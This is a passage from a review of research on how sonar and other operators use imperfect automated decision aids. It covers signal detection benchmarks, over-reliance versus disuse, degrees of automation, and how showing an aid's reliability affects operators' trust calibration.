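When alert, operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it. The data favoured no difference by a factor of about 5.5, but the aid could still have helped or harmed slightly. The students in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* also gained little or nothing from their aid.

One reason may be that circling a target did little to make operators report it. The disuse score shows that alert operators accepted 78% of the correct cues, almost exactly the share of targets they found without a cue. This would make sense if the operators rarely overlooked targets and mostly failed to recognise them. A circle shows where to look, so it wouldn't help an operator who had already looked there and decided that the object was a rock.

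The study also reports false alarm rates of about 80%, both with and without the aid. The rates are this high largely because of the scoring. Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled a target of another type or rejected a false cue, so correctly passing over a rock did not count. Suppose an unaided operator marks 16 rocks as targets, correctly labels four targets of other types and passes over 1,000 other objects. The study's method gives a false alarm rate of 16/20, or 80%, while counting all the non-targets gives 16/1,020, or about 1.6%.

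The same scoring lowered the study's measure of sensitivity, A', on which guessing scores 0.5. A' was 0.58 with the aid and 0.55 without it, but the operators were probably much better than these figures suggest. The scoring also treated aided and unaided searches differently. With the aid, rejecting a false cue counted as a correct rejection, which operators could not get in unaided searches, and rejecting a correct cue counted as a miss even if the operator had marked the target.

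### Fatigue or practice?

The tired operators worked faster and still found about 80% of the targets. No tired operators searched without the aid, so it may not have contributed to this result. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, operators without an aid also kept up their performance over a similar period awake. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the most likely explanation.

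The operators became worse at judging their own accuracy. Their confidence in their hits stayed at about 3.6 out of 5, but their confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to inspect or neutralise an object, so misplaced confidence could waste vehicle time or put people at risk. When operators were alert, the aid made little difference to how well their confidence separated right calls from wrong ones (0.75 with the aid, 0.74 without it).

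Operators also reported less trust in the aid on the questionnaire, but they did not reject more of its correct cues.

Fatigue may not have caused these changes, because the most tired operators were also the most practised and had seen the most false cues. Operators who used the aid in their first search, at 07:00, accepted 31% of false cues. Those who first used it at 18:00, after an unaided search, accepted 23%, although they were at least as alert. Misuse then stayed between 21% and 23% for the rest of the night. Practice seems a more likely cause than fatigue, but the comparison splits a small sample in two and is statistically inconclusive. The test for a change in misuse across the whole experiment is also inconclusive, which slightly weakens the researchers' conclusion that misuse stayed the same.

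Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue, partly because operators' ratings of their familiarity with the aid did not change. This is weak evidence because people can become disappointed with a system without feeling that they know it better. The researchers acknowledge that repeated use may have contributed.

### How well could an operator and an aid do together?

Outsiders cannot calculate how well Smith's operators should have done with the aid because its accuracy is secret. Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for experiments where the aid's accuracy is known.

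Suppose an operator has a d' of 1.5 and an aid has a d' of 2.0. Each gives every contact a score for how much it resembles a target. On both scales, non-targets average 0 and scores have a standard deviation of 1. Targets average 1.5 on the operator's scale and 2.0 on the aid's. The two scores can be combined by multiplying them by weights w1 and w2 and adding the results. Targets then average w1d1 + w2d2. If the two make independent errors, the standard deviation of the total is √(w1² + w2²). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the combined d', which is highest when each weight is proportional to that party's own d':

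combined d' = √(d1² + d2²)

For 1.5 and 2.0, the best result is 2.5. Equal weights give 2.47, so an operator can come very close to that without knowing exactly how much better the aid is.

Independent errors are unlikely in sonar, where the operator and the aid usually examine the same signal, and a rock shaped like a mine can fool both. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

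combined d' = √((d1² + d2² − 2ρd1d2) / (1 − ρ²))

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the combined d' to about 2.08, barely better than the aid alone. At 0.75, the combined d' is exactly 2.0, the same as for the aid alone, so the operator's judgement adds nothing. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence, for example, when the operator listens to a contact that the aid has classified from its spectrum.

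These formulas also assume that the operator sees the aid's score. A yes/no cue carries less information, because a contact that barely passes the aid's threshold is marked the same way as an obvious mine. The operator's best response is to adjust their own threshold according to the cue. If half the contacts are targets and the aid's threshold is neutral, 84% of its alerts are correct, or odds of 5.3 to 1. The operator should then overrule an alert only if what they see is at least 5.3 times as likely to come from a non-target as from a target. When the aid gives no alert, overruling it takes equally strong evidence that the contact is a target.

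*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out this calculation and gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar:

best d' with a yes/no cue ≈ √(d1² + d2² − 0.3d1d2)

For 1.5 and 2.0, this is about 2.31. The table converts the benchmarks to accuracy, assuming that half the contacts are targets and thresholds are neutral.

| Who decides, and how | d' | Correct |
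|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1.5 | 77% |
| Coin toss whenever operator and aid disagree | 1.7 | 81% |
| Aid alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Best use of the aid's score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Best use of a yes/no cue, independent errors | 2.3 | 87% |
| Best use of the aid's score, independent errors | 2.5 | 89% |

### What aided people achieve

People usually fall well short of these benchmarks. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) analysed three experiments with 108 adults recruited at an Australian university. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid had a d' of 3.0 and was right 93% of the time. The researchers told participants this figure and, after every image, whether they had been right. In two of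 the experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14".

Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time. The aid raised their sensitivity (d') by 0.54 on average, which left them 1.00 below the ideal use of graded evidence and 0.69 below the best use of a yes/no cue. They were also 0.29 below the result of leaving every decision to whichever was better overall, themselves or the aid. Neither seeing the strength of the aid's evidence nor being rewarded for correct answers gave a measurable benefit.

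This is disuse of a very good aid, under conditions that should have encouraged people to use it. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a similar task, and their performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when they most needed help. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient use of an aid by people comparing faces.

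Participants in the dot experiments could see at once whether they had been right, and neither colour was rare. Sonar operators don't get immediate feedback, and targets are rare. When nearly all alerts are false, operators lose much less by resisting them, so the size of the shortfall probably does not apply to sonar. Sonar operators may still adjust too little to the aid's quality, since this failure appears in several different tasks.

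### Do people end up always following or always ignoring an aid?

Bartlett and McCarley found two explanations that fitted their data about equally well. In one, everybody adjusts their threshold in the direction of the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person has a fixed tendency to defer to the aid when they disagree with it, and these tendencies range evenly from never to always. They prefer the first explanation because they think it unlikely that people would show no common tendency. A crew whose members all adjust too little would need different training from one in which some operators always obey the aid and others never do.

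Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, observed something closer to the second pattern. They asked 41 university students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching for people in photographs from a simulated drone. The students could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". Over 100 trials, 70% of its "danger" alerts and 84% of its "safe" messages were correct, and students learned the result after each trial.

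The researchers recorded how often students reported a threat after an alert without looking at the photographs. The average rose from 29% of alerts in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last, but few students were near that average. The number who did this for more than 90% of alerts rose from 4 to 16, while the number who did it for fewer than 10% fell only from 19 to 15. The number who nearly always accepted a "safe" cue without looking rose from 8 to 20.

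The 15 students at the low end may have been ignoring the aid, but a student who checked the photographs after every alert and then agreed with it would also have scored zero. The experiment therefore shows that students drifted towards following the aid without checking, but does not show a comparable drift towards ignoring it.

Following the aid was a reasonable way to earn points. Students' tracking scores rose from 156 to 202, while their detection scores hardly changed. But a student who always followed the aid would have been wrong on 9 of its 30 alerts and missed 11 threats that it labeled "safe". A sonar operator with several contacts to track has a similar reason to skip checks, and the penalty for a mistake may come much later or not at all.

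### How well do sonar operators classify by ear?

None of these tasks involved listening. The best public baseline for passive sonar comes from a computer-run refresher course that Mackie describes in the 1974 summary. Experienced submarine sonarmen classified each recorded contact four times, with more information at each step:

| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| A ten-second recording | 39% |
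| Up to five minutes of further listening | 44% |
| The operator's own beat count and judgement on eight standard clues | 49% |
| The correct beat count and clues, shown by the computer | 57% |

The last step resembles using a perfect aid that reports evidence without naming the contact. Even with the right clues, the sonarmen misclassified 43% of contacts, so an aid that only improved perception would leave many errors. Mackie concluded that the men made mistakes both in recognising clues and in reasoning from them. Part of the gain from 49% to 57% may have come from trying the same contact again. These figures can't be compared with the scores of 50% to 70% from Mackie's earlier active-sonar tests, because the sonars and categories were different.

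Some aids help without proposing an answer. Mackie's team built a tape deck with recordings of known target types for operators to compare with an unknown contact. Experienced sonar technicians classified significantly better with it, and those who were below average without it gained the most. An operator using such a device still has to judge the match but has no label to accept uncritically. In a Navy study by Abrams and Winchell, a logic tree that led operators from the clues to a conclusion also improved classification.

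The nearest test of wrong advice in passive sonar is still Mackie's experiment, in which false suggestions changed the clues that experienced listeners reported. Studies of modern aids have not provided a closer test. Matthews and colleagues simulated the analysis of ships' acoustic signatures and confirmed by experiment that a decision aid improved performance as predicted, but their published summary does not report how often operators accepted wrong advice. In *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties*, participants made more errors when signals were numerous and weak, but they had no aid.

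The game that Facino and colleagues proposed in 2024 could supply the missing figures. Its software stores the true identity of every contact, and the researchers deliberately make its advice less accurate, so they could count each time a player accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice. They planned to test at least 60 people with no AI, a neutral AI and an AI that responds to the operator's mental state. The game was still a prototype when they described it, and they reported no results.

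### Does experience help?

Experience seems to help operators less than expected. Mackie found very large differences in ability among submarine sonar personnel, and experience explained only part of them. After three hours of training on clues, novices recognised them correctly 76% of the time, about as well as experienced petty officers. The novices had more trouble using the clues to classify contacts, scoring only about 10% above chance, or 19% above chance if they had learned a formal decision procedure.

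Experienced operators may also lack practice with the contacts that matter most. During the refresher course, accuracy on one important type of target rose from 18% to 48%, while accuracy on some other types fell. An aid could be particularly useful for such rare types, but operators would have little experience to help them catch its mistakes.

Experience can also affect whose advice people prefer. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 French military student pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators in a simulated ground-attack mission. In each of 64 trials, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images of possible targets, one from a soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground and the other from an autonomous drone. The screen showed each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

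When the two sources were equally reliable, students chose the human's image 60% of the time and operational aircrew chose it 71% of the time. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and neither choice would have reduced accuracy. Choices between unequally reliable sources are more informative. When the human was more reliable, students still chose the AI in 24% of trials and operational aircrew in 11%. When the AI was more reliable, students still chose the human in 37% of trials and operational aircrew in 28%. Operational aircrew followed the better source more consistently, but both groups chose the less reliable source more often when it was the human than when it was the AI.

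Marchand and colleagues found no preference for machines over human advisers and concluded that automation bias was absent, but their task did not test whether people accept a machine's label without checking other evidence. The operational aircrew were also older and had been on real missions of this kind, so the study cannot separate the effects of age, experience and familiarity with human controllers.

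### Is over-reliance or disuse the larger problem?

In controlled experiments with a good aid, people usually lose more accuracy by underusing it than by relying on it too much. Bartlett and McCarley's participants would have done better by always deferring to the better judge, and Marchand's aircrew wrongly rejected the AI more often than they wrongly chose it. Schuler and Yang's students are a partial exception, because many of them stopped checking whether the aid was right. They also had a second task to attend to, as sonar operators often do.

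When targets are rare, operators' errors shift toward accepting wrong cues. The mine-hunting aid from the earlier example, at its strict setting, gives 78 true and 11,988 false alerts among 100,000 contacts. If operators treated these alerts as the alert operators in Smith and colleagues' study treated theirs, they would reject about 17 of the 78 mines and accept about 3,200 harmless objects. Fewer than 2% of the accepted contacts would be mines. Operators who saw so many false alerts would probably accept fewer of them, but they would probably also reject more of the mines.

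If a crew sends a vehicle to inspect each accepted contact, the 17 rejected mines are the more serious error because a ship may later sail over them. Wrongly accepted contacts are more dangerous if the crew is about to use a weapon, so over-reliance is probably the greater risk when an aid recommends an attack, even though laboratory studies more often find disuse. Making operators more trusting or more sceptical would only reduce one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, operators need evidence, beyond the dashed circle that Smith's operators got, to help them tell the aid's right calls from its wrong ones.

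## What changes when the aid recommends an action?

In most of the experiments so far, the aid marked or named something and left people to decide what to do about it. An aid can also make some of that decision. Researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. Ranking systems in this way goes back to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on remotely controlled undersea machines.

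### One contact at four degrees of automation

Suppose a submarine's towed array picks up faint machinery noise from a trawler. The noise resembles that of a diesel submarine, and the aid's classifier misclassifies the trawler as one.

| The aid | What it does with this contact | What the operator still handles |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Splits the sound into frequencies and marks a steady line | The whole classification, from listening to comparing signatures, and the choice of action |
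| Names | Labels the contact "diesel submarine" | Checking the label against the sound, and the choice of action |
| Advises | Recommends firing a torpedo | Approving or refusing, with as much checking as time allows |
| Acts unless vetoed | Fires after 30 seconds if nobody objects | Stopping the attack before the time runs out |

The operator can listen to the trawler's sound in all four cases, but has less need to in each successive one. If the aid only displays the sound, someone must study it before reporting a classification. Once the aid names the contact, the operator can pass on the label unchecked, though the crew must still discuss what to do, and somebody may ask how sure they are.

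When the aid recommends firing a torpedo, the operator must consider the contact's position, the rules of engagement and the danger to their own submarine, as well as the contact's identity. If the operator has 30 seconds to veto the attack, it goes ahead unless they act. The sonar operators Amick describes take 30 to 45 seconds to analyse a contact's sound, so the veto period could run out before they finish.

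According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, military automation already ranges from software that offers suggestions to systems that make and carry out decisions without having to inform the human. But researchers have no agreed way to rank some aids by their degree of automation. For example, an aid that gives a single firm label and no advice does more of the analysis, while one that lists three possible labels and suggests a change of course does more of the choosing.

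### The lumberjack effect

More automation generally helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed.

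The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by result, then averaged the rank correlations, which can run from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.24 for workload, −0.29 for awareness and −0.34 for performance after people had to take over. These figures show how consistently the results changed in one direction as automation increased, but not how large the changes were, because the ranking only recorded whether differences were statistically significant.

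The trade-off looked much steeper in the six studies that compared aids supporting analysis with aids that also chose or carried out actions, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. These correlations are the main statistical reason for treating the step from naming a target to recommending an action as especially dangerous, but they are weak evidence. Only two of the six studies seem to have contributed to the −0.90, both from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, described below, people whose aid recommended actions took over just as well as people whose aid only gave a diagnosis. The decline appeared only among those whose aid also carried out the actions.

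The meta-analysis measured how well people took over after an aid had broken down completely, when they could see that they no longer had it. Noticing bad advice is a different problem, because an aid that labels a trawler as a submarine appears to be working normally.

Of the eleven studies that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. Cummings and Mitchell's 2007 study of people supervising several drones was one of the four that found no effect. Most of the 18 studies used students, and only three used experts.

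### A dispute about expert operators

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from research on experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on trained crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews used computerised procedures to test a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Higher degrees of automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and they improved the crews' awareness on the researchers' measure.

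Wickens and colleagues replied that the study should have made the aid fail. Instead, a valve in the plant stuck while the aid kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important instead of what the readings were. The study had no measure of routine performance, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did show more of the expected problems at higher degrees of automation.

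The first objection is the most important for sonar, because a sonar crew has to notice when its aid is wrong and the nuclear crews never faced that problem. But the reply does not remove Jamieson and Skraaning's broader reason for doubt. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict how people will perform in a control room. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work settings.

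### Managing tracks in a simulated submarine

The closest public match to a submarine control room is an Australian experiment, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022). Participants monitored the position and heading of contacts to classify them, marked each contact's closest point of approach, and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommended actions, and a third had automation that carried out the actions. Late in the task, the automation recommended a wrong classification to the second group and entered one for the third.

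Recommendations lowered workload and improved performance on the tasks they covered, but people did worse on the tasks they still had to do alone. When the automation acted for them, performance on the automated tasks was perfect by default until the automation failed. Workload also fell, and people's awareness, performance on their other tasks and performance after returning to manual control were no worse than with no automation.

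However, people whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice the wrong classification than people who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had no automation. So a crew can have a good general picture of nearby contacts and still overlook one wrong label. An awareness test covering the whole display may not reveal that oversight.

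One possible reason is that people have to respond to a recommendation. Someone who has to enter each classification must at least read the suggested one, whereas a classification the software has already entered looks like any other entry on the screen. Recommendations also took up attention, which could explain the worse performance on the other tasks.

Part of the "action" in this experiment was the classification itself. The experiment was therefore closer to comparing suggested labels with labels entered without the operator's approval than to comparing the naming of a contact with a recommendation to attack it. Participants also classified contacts by their movements on a display, not by their sound. The result applies best to the captain's plot, where automatic labels could build up without anyone having listened to the contacts.

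### When the aid fails to act

An aid that acts can also fail by doing nothing. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this with 204 undergraduates in a simulated air traffic control task. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on, and clicked on pairs to separate them if they would come within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

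For half the students, the aid highlighted all pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which ones would come too close. For the other half, the aid moved one aircraft of each conflicting pair to a new altitude and logged the change. Each student faced 30 conflicts over 90 minutes. The aid handled 24 correctly, making it 80% reliable, and failed to highlight or resolve the other six.

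Students whose aid acted took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the aid missed than students whose aid only highlighted pairs, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. The first group trusted their aid more and raised fewer false alarms. They also tended to report lower workload and less engagement, but these differences were small and uncertain.

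The delay may be due partly to a difference in practice. All the students had practised manually for half an hour beforehand, but only those with the highlighting aid then had to judge separations constantly, because it also marked at least 18 pairs that would pass safely. The other students needed to judge separations only to check their aid or to find a conflict it had missed.

Each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, also made the student an estimated 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. A rise in trust made success 1.36 times more likely, although an earlier experiment by members of the same team found that rising trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict the aid's errors. If so, a supervisor could not tell from high trust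 alone whether an operator was likely to miss something.

These failures were all omissions, so the experiment is about operators treating the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no threat. A sonar crew whose aid reports and handles threats automatically might take longer to respond to a submarine that the aid has missed. The experiment does not show whether the crew would stop the aid from attacking a trawler.

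### When the diagnosis is wrong

Two earlier studies, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), suggest that people are more easily misled by an aid that recommends an action. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that identified where ice had formed on the aircraft, or one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something did not fit. They did worst with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong advice in simulated command decisions did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option as the best.

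Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their first experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a spacecraft, which could develop nine kinds of fault. One group of fourteen worked without an aid, and a second group of fourteen had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The third group's aid also listed recommended actions. The fourth group's aid did all this and carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Every student could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the researchers warned them to do so.

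The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one:

| Group | Made a wrong diagnosis on this fault |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and execution | 5 of 14 |

Having an aid clearly made a difference, but people showed no sign of following the wrong diagnosis more often when the aid recommended actions or carried them out. The groups were too small to rule out an increase. If the true rates in two of the groups had been 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would have detected the difference less than half the time.

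The aids still reduced the total number of errors. Students without one misdiagnosed about 9% of faults during this period, or roughly 1.7 of the 19. Students with an aid made almost no errors when it was right, so they averaged about 0.4 errors. If they had kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, they would have done better without the aid only if it was wrong on more than about one fault in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for repairs but not for decisions to attack.

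The degree of automation affected how people checked the aid's diagnoses. All the aided groups saw the same diagnoses, but their aids differed in how much they did after students accepted a diagnosis. Students whose aid carried out the repair took about 21 seconds to deal with a diagnosis, compared with 28 seconds or more in the other aided groups. Part of this gap may be the time the others needed to choose a repair from a menu. But on the most complex faults, where a proper check meant trying out a control and watching the result, the students whose aid carried out the repair also skipped more of the necessary steps.

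Students whose aid had carried out the repairs also became slightly worse at keeping the system stable once the researchers took the aid away at the end, while those who had carried out repairs themselves became better at it. All three groups could still diagnose faults. By analogy, a crew would probably stay in practice at steering evasive manoeuvres if its aid only recommended them, but might not if the aid performed them.

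### Looking without seeing

Making people check the evidence does not necessarily prevent these errors. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who spotted the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the aid that carried out repairs. They stopped the simulation after the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened all of these readings but could not recall them correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the flow was actually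 much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

This resembles the effect of suggestions on the sonar listeners in Mackie's experiment. It also means a record of which displays an operator opened cannot prove that the operator checked the classification.

Seeing the aid fail once made students much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. The early failure reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking nearly everything even after that. In this simulation, a red warning light stayed on after a wrong repair, so students could discover the aid's mistake, whereas a sonar crew rarely gets such a signal.

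### Advice about where to steer

The recommending aids in these experiments also displayed a diagnosis, but Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested one that gave only advice. Psychology students, 72 in the first experiment and 56 in the second, steered a simulated ship to avoid another vessel. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to choose. The students learned their score after each of 40 scenarios.

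Caskade gave the left turn and the right turn three penalties each, all between 0 and 1: for passing close to the other ship, for straying from the original course and for breaking the rule of passing behind. It recommended the turn with the lower total. The students knew which factors counted but not how the aid combined them.

| Advice to turn | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
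| First experiment (4 of 32 wrong) | 72% | 68% |
| Second experiment (8 of 32 wrong) | 75% | 57% |

These averages give a d' of about 0.1 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second when scored in the same way as the alert mine hunters' responses in the previous section, which gave 1.4. The students clearly had great difficulty telling good advice from bad, but they were novices on a different task, so the gap does not measure the harm done by recommending an action.

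The improvement in the second experiment may not mean that students were better at telling right advice from wrong. Caskade made mistakes only in the medium and hard scenarios, and students followed its advice less as scenarios became harder (81% of the time in easy ones, 73% in medium ones and 64% in hard ones). They could therefore have rejected more of the wrong advice simply by distrusting the aid whenever a scenario looked hard. Pharmer and colleagues had instead expected people to rely on the aid more when they needed more help.

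In the second experiment, students who rejected wrong advice passed about 21 pixels from the other ship, while those who accepted it passed 56 to 58 pixels away. This is puzzling because rejecting a wrong turn should normally have made the passage safer, so the figures for wrong advice warrant some caution.

Prior training also affected whether students followed the advice. In the first experiment, they followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time but correct advice to turn left only 61% of the time, because a left turn broke the rule they had just learned. Naval crews also learn standard responses, and they may be slow to question an aid that recommends one.

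### Is recommending riskier than naming?

An aid that recommends an attack needs an estimate of what the contact is, and a view of how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the contact is an enemy submarine, M the harm from leaving a submarine alone, and W the harm from attacking a trawler. If the aid tries to minimise expected harm, it recommends attacking when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as:

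p > W / (W + M)

If attacking a trawler is nine times as bad as sparing a submarine, the aid should recommend an attack only when the probability that the contact is a submarine is above 90%. If the designers treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. An operator who sees only the word "attack" cannot tell which threshold the aid used. Mackie complained in 1964 that three labels lost too much of the sonar operator's information, and a recommendation alone loses more.

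The threshold can also be very low. Turning away from a possible submarine does little harm if the contact is a trawler. If failing to turn away from a real submarine would be 99 times as bad as turning unnecessarily, the aid should recommend turning whenever the probability of a submarine is above 1%. Turning can therefore be good advice even when the contact is almost certainly harmless. The danger is that the crew mistakes this advice for a classification of the contact as a submarine and starts preparing a weapon.

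Some of the disagreement with Caskade may have been of this kind. In the first experiment, students refused about a quarter of its recommendations to stay on course, all of which were correct. When they turned instead, they passed the other ship at about twice the distance (69 pixels compared with 33). They may have understood the situation but given more weight to safety, or less to avoiding a detour, than the aid's scoring did. Counting every refusal as disuse would miss this possibility. In a control room, the captain would need to know whether the operator doubts the aid's classification or how it weighs the consequences of each action, because only doubt about the classification calls for another look at the sonar data.

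When an aid recommends an action instead of naming the contact, the greater risk is probably that it hides the classification. Designers can avoid this by keeping the label, its probability and the evidence next to the advice. It is less certain that a recommendation does further harm when the classification remains visible. The studies with pilots and command decisions suggest that it does, but Manzey's student participants accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often with and without recommended actions. Even if operators accept the same share of errors, they have time to correct a wrong label but may not have time to correct a wrong recommendation to fire.

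The case against letting the aid act is stronger, because people noticed fewer errors in the submarine simulation, responded later in air traffic control and skipped more difficult checks in the spacecraft. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. In its experiment, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they controlled the release than under full automation. But faster responses only show that pilots are alert, and an alert pilot can still release a weapon at a target that the computer has misidentified.

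Letting an aid act unless the operator vetoes it is not necessarily worse than having it ask for approval. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also described by Manzey and colleagues, people with a veto spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses than people whose aid only made recommendations, and they performed better after it broke down. The comparison is hard to interpret because practice effects were strong and the veto group had a fixed waiting period, so they could not save time by agreeing quickly. Whether a sonar crew used such a delay to listen again might depend on how many other contacts it had to deal with.

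## Does telling operators how reliable the aid is help them?

Showing the evidence next to an aid's advice helps only if operators can use that evidence to tell right advice from wrong. To help them do this, designers can provide the aid's average accuracy, its confidence about the current contact, and the reasons for its answer.

Knowing an aid's average accuracy helps operators decide how much weight to give it in general. If it classifies 80% of contacts correctly, an operator should want fairly strong evidence before overruling it, but the average doesn't help them find the 20% of labels that are wrong. A confidence figure for each contact can help operators choose which labels to check, so they can accept one marked 95% and spend the time on one marked 60%. Showing the aid's reasons can help them catch errors that the confidence figure misses. If the display shows which tonal led the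 aid to choose "diesel submarine", the operator can check it and may find that it comes from another ship.

Researchers can measure trust calibration with d', counting accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, as in the earlier figures for the mine hunters. An operator who accepts 90% of all advice, right or wrong, scores zero. One who accepts 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice scores 1.8, though both might report the same trust on a questionnaire.

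### Averages and reputations

Knowing an aid's average reliability seems to do little by itself. In the Dalhousie mine experiment, students who knew the false alarm rate did not become better at telling mines from other objects. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still used it too little.

People respond to an aid's reputation, even when it is false. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, recruited 115 students and analysed the results of 106. Of these, 80 had an aid. The students saw each simulated radar image for one second and decided whether it contained an enemy soldier or vehicle. Half the aided students read that their aid came from a top military research firm and was already in use. The others read that theirs came from a small technical college and fell below the military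 standard.

The two aids performed identically. Students with the supposedly expert aid raised false alarms on 51% of images without a target, compared with 45% for those with the other aid. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting the other factors aside, was 0.07. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. Overall detection scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

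### A voice that signals doubt

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) report the clearest improvement in trust calibration, in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They asked 98 undergraduates to classify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analysed the results of 93 students. For each ship, an aid called SAM, which was right half the time, announced a class (warship or merchant) and one of eight headings. The student accepted this or entered a different answer, then learned the correct one.

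Some students saw a humanoid robot's face on the screen, and others saw a camera lens. SAM spoke in a monotone, with a pitch that rose and fell at random, or with a questioning rise on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

| SAM's voice | Trust calibration (d') | Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) | Trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | 4.99 | 4.55 |
| Random inflection | 2.16 | 4.97 | 4.90 |
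| Inflection that signalled errors | 4.54 | 5.79 | 5.39 |

A d' of 2.06 means responding correctly to about 85% of the advice, and 4.54 means about 99%, if the person is equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

The face made no difference to calibration, with the data favouring no effect by a factor of about 3.7. But this was a weak test of faces, because the students did not rate the robot as more human-like than the lens. The voice with random inflection is better evidence that human-like features don't help by themselves, because students rated it as more human-like than the monotone voice but used SAM's advice no better.

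The questionnaire alone would not have shown most of this. Students with the informative voice had more than twice the calibration score of those with the random one, but there was almost no statistical evidence that the two groups differed in reported trust. Among students with the random voice, reported trust had no correlation with how well they used the advice. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, also question whether trust explains how people respond to alarms, though Yamani's results suggest that it partly does.

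The improvement in calibration depended on a signal no real classifier could give. SAM's voice rose on every error and never on a correct answer. With only two classes, "merchant" said with a rising voice meant the ship was a warship. The students in this group were also the only ones who learned what the inflection meant and practised recognising it.

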